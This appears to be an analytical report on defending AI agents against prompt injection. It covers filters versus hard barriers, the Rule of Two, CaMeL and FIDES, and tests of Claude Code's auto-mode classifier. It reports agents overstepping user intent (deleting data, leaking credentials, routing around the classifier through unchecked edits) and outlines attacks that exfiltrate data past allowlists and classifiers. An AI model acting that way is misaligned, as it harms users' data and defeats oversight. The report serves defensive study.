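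The spread model gives the opposite incentive. Protection in that model also stops attacks that come from other agents, so each company that buys it makes the others safer and gives them less reason to buy it. Which model fits depends on what the filter checks. If the company screens email from strangers but lets its assistant act freely on messages from partners' assistants, its safety depends on what protection those partners have bought. Screening partners' messages as well would protect the company from gaps in their protection and help stop attacks from spreading.

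## Whether one route can be closed completely

Willison calls 99% a failing grade for a filter, but he doesn't expect a company to stop every attack. He and other critics of percentages would rather completely block something narrower, such as every way data can leave the company's AI assistant. If no data can leave, an attacker whose hostile email gets past the filter still can't steal a file.

### Checking every access

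The idea dates back to at least 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object against current permissions. A system that checks a user's permission in the morning and relies on that result all day breaks the principle, because someone may have withdrawn the permission at noon.

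The component that makes these checks is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It has to meet three conditions:

- Every access goes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A language model that screens an agent's actions can check every action, but hostile text can sway its judgement, and nobody can fully verify a program with billions of parameters. A fixed rule outside the model, such as a blocked network connection, can apply to every action, resist tampering and be fully verified. Even then, checking every action only ensures that the system always applies its permissions, and someone still has to choose the right ones.

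Developers can easily break the first condition by accident. Anthropic's 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes three such flaws in the coding agent Claude Code. The program asked users whether they trusted a project's folder. That check worked, but the program processed some of the folder's contents before asking, so a hostile project could run code before the user had agreed. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing this processing until after the user accepts.

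### Removing one part of the trifecta

Stealing data through the company's assistant requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Closing the way out stops the theft, and so does removing either of the other two. An assistant that can't access private data has nothing worth leaking, and one that never reads text from outsiders can't receive their instructions.

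Filtering each part still lets some thefts through. Suppose the company installs three independent filters. One stops 80% of hostile texts, one stops 80% of improper attempts to read private files, and one stops 80% of improper outgoing messages. A theft has to get past all three, which happens in 0.8% of attempts (20% × 20% × 20%).

| Attempts | Chance of a theft with three filters | Chance of a theft with one part removed |
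|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 55% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0% |

The filters would prevent more than 99% of small, separate thefts, but they can't protect one secret from someone who tries 1,000 times. Removing one part works equally well against every attacker, but it only prevents theft. Even if the assistant can't send data out, a hostile email could still make it delete files or give its user a false answer.

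Closing the exit also takes more than removing the email tool. Willison counts any web request as a possible exit, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the assistant shows its user to click. He notes that AI companies have promptly fixed almost all the leaks researchers reported in their products, usually by closing the exit. But users can recreate the trifecta by connecting tools from different suppliers, and then no supplier can protect them.

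### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned this reasoning into a design rule, which it named the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than external communication in Willison's trifecta, because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or buying something.

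Willison liked the rule but objected that one of the permitted pairs can still do harm. An agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things might, for example, wreck a public website on a stranger's instructions without seeing private data. Meta had marked this pair as safe in its diagram, and changed the label to "lower risk" after his criticism. He also recognized that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. His objection is correct. Limiting an agent to two of the properties prevents the theft of private data, but the risk of other harm depends on what the agent can change.

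Applying the rule to only one session at a time leaves another gap. Anthropic warns that agents keep more and more information between sessions, and that an injection saved in that information comes back each time the agent starts. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no private data, and save a note from it. If the agent acts on that note on Tuesday, when it has private data, the two sessions together would break the rule even though each one complies with it.

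Human approval is also a weak substitute for removing a property. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

The rule also depends on correct labels. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar scheme by Tim Kellogg, who gives each of the three risks a colour and allows no agent or tool more than two colours. Red Hat cautions that input that was once trustworthy may not remain so. For instance, a company might label its own customer database as trusted even though customers fill in some of the fields.

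### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Many useful agents need all three properties. An agent can still be fairly safe if it decides what to do before it reads anything hostile. In Willison's example, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss. The agent plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before opening the calendar. A hostile calendar entry could corrupt the text of the email but not change who receives it.

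This doesn't work when the agent has to find the recipient in the untrusted text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, deals with that case. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

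1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The planning model never sees what it returns.
3. The software that runs the program attaches tags to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so the software treats it as untrusted too.
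4. Before each use of a tool, the software compares the tags with a policy. If Bob's address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the software can ask the user first.

Willison had proposed the first two steps in 2023. The DeepMind paper pointed out that a hostile email could still make the second model return the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the reminder there. The tags and the policy are meant to prevent this.

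CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. This doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. The guarantee doesn't cover the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists that trust among the gaps to close before companies rely on the system. The gap matters because attackers can also deceive users. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented this.

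### What CaMeL achieves in tests

The standard test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with 629 combinations of a task and an attack. In the original paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) later reran CaMeL's published software. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%.

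The choice of model and settings probably explains much of this difference. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data, and stronger models are better at that. The policy checks also matter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching them on halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. A company should judge usefulness and security from the same configuration.

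Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the tagging. CaMeL loses track of secret data in some programs, and it doesn't track the code that reruns a failed plan, so repeated runs could reveal a secret bit by bit. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tagging is sound. Garby and colleagues built a replacement with computer-checked proofs, which brings it closer to Anderson's third condition than any other system here. In the banking tests, the replacement completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. As the two successful attacks illustrate, a proof covers only the property it states, and an attacker may be able to do harm without violating that property.

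CaMeL's guarantee also weakens when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines teams in which one agent gives orders to the others and each agent runs CaMeL. Text that the first agent handles as untrusted data can end up in its message to the second, which treats the whole message as a trusted instruction. The team as a whole then lacks the guarantee, even though each agent keeps its own. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, any team of this kind with a source of untrusted content has this flaw. Its proposed fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the second agent's planning model never sees the data.

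| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent had already removed more than 98% of the successful attacks, and all the remaining ones used the gap between agents. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the separate channels lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and the channels by another 0.85.

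GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL, so a company judging by the test alone would see no need for the defence. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the result as general resistance. CaMeL's guarantee should still hold when attackers adapt.

Agents that operate a computer through the screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at each screen before choosing their next action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out in advance what to do for every screen it could predict. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

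Attackers couldn't add a step to these plans, but they could mislead the model that reads the screen and so choose which branch the agent took. Policies help little here, because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against such steering to work only some of the time. A company that closes the first route completely therefore still has a second that it can only partly cover.

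### Adoption and successors

Few companies use this kind of design yet. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reported that no version of CaMeL was ready for commercial use and that none of the main coding agents had adopted anything like it. The closest thing to a commercial release is FIDES, a related system that Microsoft added in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents.

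Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. After an agent reads a stranger's bug report, FIDES can block it from changing files for the rest of that run. After it reads a private file, FIDES can block it from posting a public comment. The model still selects which actions to attempt, but it cannot influence whether the labels allow them.

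By default, FIDES treats whatever an unlabelled tool returns as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can reopen the route that all the others close. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, in which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should switch to a stricter default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until they had labelled every tool.

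Google's platform for business agents now uses a looser check, which compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's intent and with rules in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Plain-language rules are easier to write than policies in code, but applying them takes interpretation, so this check is unlikely to give a guarantee like CaMeL's. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, extends CaMeL with formal logic for verifying a plan before the agent runs it.

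### Lockdown Mode

To close routes by which data could leave ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for business customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages in this mode. Reading a stored copy sends nothing outside OpenAI's network, whereas a request for a live page can carry stolen data to the site's owner.

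The setting also switches off file downloads, images from the web, network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its editor, and the modes in which it does long research or acts for the user. On personal accounts, it blocks live connections to other services when they conflict with its protections.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists several risks that the setting doesn't remove. Hostile instructions can still reach ChatGPT through an uploaded file or a stored web page, and can still make its answers wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In large organisations, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and data could leak through any of these. A personal user can also switch the protection off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, partly because someone may discover a new technique or a combination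 of features that it didn't foresee.

OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says that most people don't need it. A calculation supports that advice. If the missing features cost a user $500 a year in lost work, and the setting removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a leak, it is worth using only when a leak would cost more than $500,000. A leak may well cost more than that for an executive who discusses a merger with ChatGPT, but it would cost far less for someone who uses it for recipes.

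Willison approved of Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgement. He also concluded that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't protect robustly against a determined data thief.

### Leaks through approved destinations

Many agents can't do their work without outbound network traffic, so their developers often allow it only to a list of approved destinations. Several products with such lists have still leaked data.

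Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, let its agent's replies load images only from a list of approved web addresses. Willison reports that the list still contained a domain whose registration had expired. In 2025 security researchers registered the domain and showed that the agent could send customer data to it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second control that stops the agent from creating links to untrusted addresses. The software had checked every request, as complete mediation requires, but the list it used was out of date.

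Anthropic had a different problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on the list of allowed destinations. But anyone can open an account on those servers, and researchers showed that a hostile file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now intercepts this traffic inside the sandbox and passes only requests that carry the session's own credentials, so an upload to another account fails.

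Anthropic concluded that approving a destination amounts to a "capability grant". The agent can use every function available at that address, including any that an attacker can use to receive data. If a list has 20 approved addresses and each offers five ways to accept data, there are 100 exits, even though the address check covers all of the traffic. Developers need to count each combination of address, action and account as a separate exit.

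Data can leave a system through features that don't look like exits. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by removing the exception.

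These cases change the comparison between a barrier and a set of filters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the designers of a barrier overlooked an exit, and that attackers will find it if it exists. The chance of a theft is then 5%, however many attempts they make. The three 80% filters are better against someone who tries once, because only 0.8% of single attempts get past them, but the barrier is better against someone who tries seven or more times. A company that can afford both should keep the filters, because an attacker who finds the overlooked exit would still have to get past the filters on incoming text and private files.

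An overlooked exit is the same in every copy of the product, so unlike an isolated miss by a filter, it can be used against every customer by the first attacker to find it, until the developer closes it. Such exits are most likely to be in the parts a developer builds itself. Anthropic found that standard components, which attackers have tested for years, held up across its products, while the control that failed in Cowork was one it had written itself.

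### The cost in usefulness

How much a complete barrier limits what an agent can do depends heavily on the task. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing some of the data. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as following a shop's instructions during a purchase, and combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Without a defence, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks.

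That result is a worst case, since most workplaces have some routine tasks. If CaMeL completes 77% of routine tasks and none of the others, an office where three-quarters of the tasks are routine would complete about 58% of all its tasks.

*Kairos* (2026) tested a less strict system on the same tasks. The system completed 52% of them when there was no attack, almost as many as an undefended agent, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded. During attacks, however, it completed only 37% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 56%. Many companies would prefer this to a system that does nothing, though an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

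A barrier can also make an agent more useful, because people don't have to watch it so closely. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, its requests for permission fell by 84%. But the isolation around Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, and Anthropic could offer them only logs to read afterwards.

The company with the email assistant could use different designs for different tasks. One agent could read outside email and prepare drafts without access to private files, and a second could work with those files but never read anything from outside. A person would have to carry information between the two, because connecting them directly would recreate the trifecta.

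## How the views fare on automatic approval in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 a classifier would make these decisions by default in new sessions on most subscriptions. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Several groups have tested the classifier against accidents and deliberate attacks, so it is a good case for comparing the three views.

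### What the classifier reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that many actions never reach the classifier. The agent needs no review to read or search files, or to do anything the user's own narrow rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project.

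The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons through any action the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those pages and files and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

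When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approvals go back to the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends.

The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, since Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

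In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

For the August decision, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

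| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. Using both would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

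The study is strong evidence that people who click through approvals catch very little. It is weaker evidence about how developers treat their own work, because the testers had none of their own files to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't apply to requests where it is unclear what the user wanted.

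In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier is better than constant approval requests. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asked for more independent confirmation.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

The usual explanation is approval fatigue: people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500, and argues that designers should treat human attention as a limited budget. The testers' results fit the fatigue explanation. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

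But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed 83% of the commands even early on. Some requests don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an agent's action may require information from outside the action, such as what the agent did earlier.

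People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The reported differences imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the seven, and a model reviewing on the user's behalf blocked about 54%. Yan's participants may have had more reason to keep checking than Anthropic's testers, because they met a bad action every few requests rather than one in a whole session.

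A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. These participants faced about 11 requests instead of 18, so reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people more careful.

### Accidents in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, which is 62% lower.

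Unlike the controlled study, this comparison involves developers' real work, but users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different tasks in each. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would look slightly worse, with serious harm in 0.072% of all its sessions compared with 0.063% of all manual sessions.

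An academic test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
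|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The edits, 36.8% of the actions, never reached the classifier. The classifier reviewed 64% of the unsafe actions and blocked 30% of those, and multiplying the two gives the 19% it stopped overall. The proportional formula is therefore exact here, as it must be when the actions are already fixed. The low block rate mattered more than the unreviewed edits. Reviewing every edit with the same 30% block rate would have raised the total only from 19% to 30%, while blocking every unsafe action already under review would have raised it to 64%.

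The formula would be less reliable as a forecast, because how the agent did a job depended on the tools it had. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the underlying record instead, and no classifier checked the edit. On the task of deleting old stored files, 78 of 84 unsafe actions got through, 49 of them as edits. The agent switched to unchecked edits even though nobody was attacking the system or trying to avoid the classifier.

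Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also kept live records inside the project folder, which makes unreviewed edits more dangerous than in most software projects. Their results still show how much the value of the same classifier can vary with the type of work.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, trace many misses to limits on what a reviewer can observe. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. They tested auto mode on two sets of tasks, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier.

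| Approval system | Tasks with a harmful outcome | Tasks with hidden harm, harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Auto mode's classifier replaced by Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Caper, the researchers' own system, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows the effects to the reviewing model and undoes the command if the model rejects it. The last two rows are for the same agent and reviewing model, so the large drop in hidden harm comes mainly from giving the reviewer better information. The comparison with no approval is rougher because it used different software to run the agent. Neither row for auto mode measures Anthropic's classifier model, and an attacker who knew about Caper might write code that does nothing harmful during the trial run.

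### Attacks inside and outside the tests

Anthropic had two outside groups test auto mode against attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic the ones that worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

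Anthropic never had access to some of these attacks. Among those, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. But Apollo tested both versions on the same attacks, so the 7% isn't the rate for an attacker who had studied the revised version.

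Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the extra safeguards off. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7.

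The results for OpenAI's model in the same test better show how much an automatic reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without a reviewer and 5.8% with the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI updated that reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

Twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He had built an attack specifically for this product that made the agent run his code on the user's computer. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tried three versions five times each, and each worked three or four times. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but at least nine successes show that it wasn't close to zero.

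The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs used fixed attacks, while Rehberger adapted his to one target. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed a hidden instruction. He also noted that in a few runs the agent detected a problem and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked it from doing so.

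Rehberger says Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. He paraphrased its position as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Reports differ on who added that the real boundary is isolation from the rest of the computer and the network. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* attributes this to Anthropic, while The Next Web presents it as Rehberger's argument.

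The attack supports the view that a determined person will find what a classifier leaves open. The economic view depends on how many people will try and at what cost, which the attack doesn't show. Making a control the default may raise the reward for breaking it. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to build, succeeds 70% of the time and earns $10 per victim. If 2,000 of the people it reaches use auto mode, it earns $14,000, which is less than it cost to build. If the new default raises that number to 10,000, it earns $70,000. But an attack could already reach many people who approve requests by hand, and the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

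### What the classifier replaces

How much the classifier reduces risk depends on what the user did before. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as less risky than skipping all approvals, while the August article compared it with a typical user who clicks through approval prompts. The table below shows how many of 100 dangerous commands would run under different habits. It uses catch rates of 89% for the classifier, from the tester study, 60% for an attentive person, with Yan as the example, and 95% for a very careful person, which is an invented figure.

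| Previous habit | Commands that ran before | Commands that run with the classifier | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 11 | −89% |
| Approving like the testers | 86 | 11 | −87% |
| Catching 60% | 40 | 11 | −73% |
| Catching 95% | 5 | 11 | +120% |

The results are nearly the same against either of Anthropic's two baselines, because the testers caught so little. The last row is different, and Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

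Few users seem to review requests carefully. According to the August article, Claude Code users approved 97% of requests, though most requests were presumably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks switched off. Among command-line users, 49.5% had written rules that let some shell commands skip approval, and about 48% had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, so for these users it reviews commands that previously ran without approval.

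The new default doesn't automatically reach everyone who would gain from it, because Anthropic left users' existing choices in place. Someone who had chosen to start every session without checks keeps doing so unless they accept an invitation to switch, which some users get. Only users who had never changed the default and were still approving actions by hand are switched automatically, and they probably include some of the careful ones.

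### Whether protection invites more risk

Protection can also change how people behave. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars encourage riskier driving, because a crash is then less harmful to the driver. He concluded that the safety standards the US government had imposed on new cars in the 1960s had not reduced highway deaths, and he found some evidence that pedestrians made up a larger share of the dead. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the argument in 2003 on American seat belt laws. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, and no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

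Peltzman's argument may apply more strongly to coding agents than to seat belts, because a developer with an automatic reviewer can hand over a longer task and do something else, whereas a driver with a belt gains little by driving badly. The extra harm may fall on other people, such as colleagues whose files the agent deletes, as Peltzman argued it did on pedestrians.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about what would make them grant more autonomy. More than half of the answers were requests for agents with firmer limits, more visible actions or better ways to undo those actions. Such protections would thus lead some developers to accept more exposure.

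The survey also found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action without looking closely. Those who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, as did those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices. These are associations in a volunteer sample, so they can't show that protection caused the carelessness. People who approve more without reading may see more incidents as a result.

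The extra use needed to cancel a control's benefit is easy to calculate. If the control removes a share *s* of the harm per session and the number of sessions rises by a share *e*, the harm that remains is

(1 − s) × (1 + e)

of the original amount. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the most active developers may also have been the likeliest to adopt it. If sessions rise by 25% and auto mode removes 62% of the harm in each, as the production comparison suggests, total harm still falls by 52%. If it removes only the 25% implied by the first set of tasks in *Shall We Approve?*, total harm falls by 6%, and a rise of 33% in sessions would cancel the benefit completely.

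Sessions may also get longer, though there is less evidence on this. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, already uses auto mode for research agents that run overnight, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who has it compile daily notes unattended. On that engineer's team, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, but this figure doesn't show how often the classifier was right or what it missed.

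Even if a classifier's block rate stays constant, the risk of harm grows with the number of actions in a run. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 11% of those. The chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is about 1% in a session of 100 actions and 42% in an overnight run of 5,000. If a person approved the short session instead, and missed dangerous actions as often as the testers did, the chance would be about 8%. The overnight run is less risky per action than the session approved by a person, but it is much more likely to end in harm, and nobody is there to notice the first mistake before the agent builds on it.

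None of Anthropic's published comparisons measures harm over a whole unattended run or per completed task. The controlled study counted single commands, and the production study counted sessions regardless of length. Until someone measures that harm, a company can limit the damage from a long run by giving the agent a copy of the data and no access to live systems, and by checking the result before anyone uses it.
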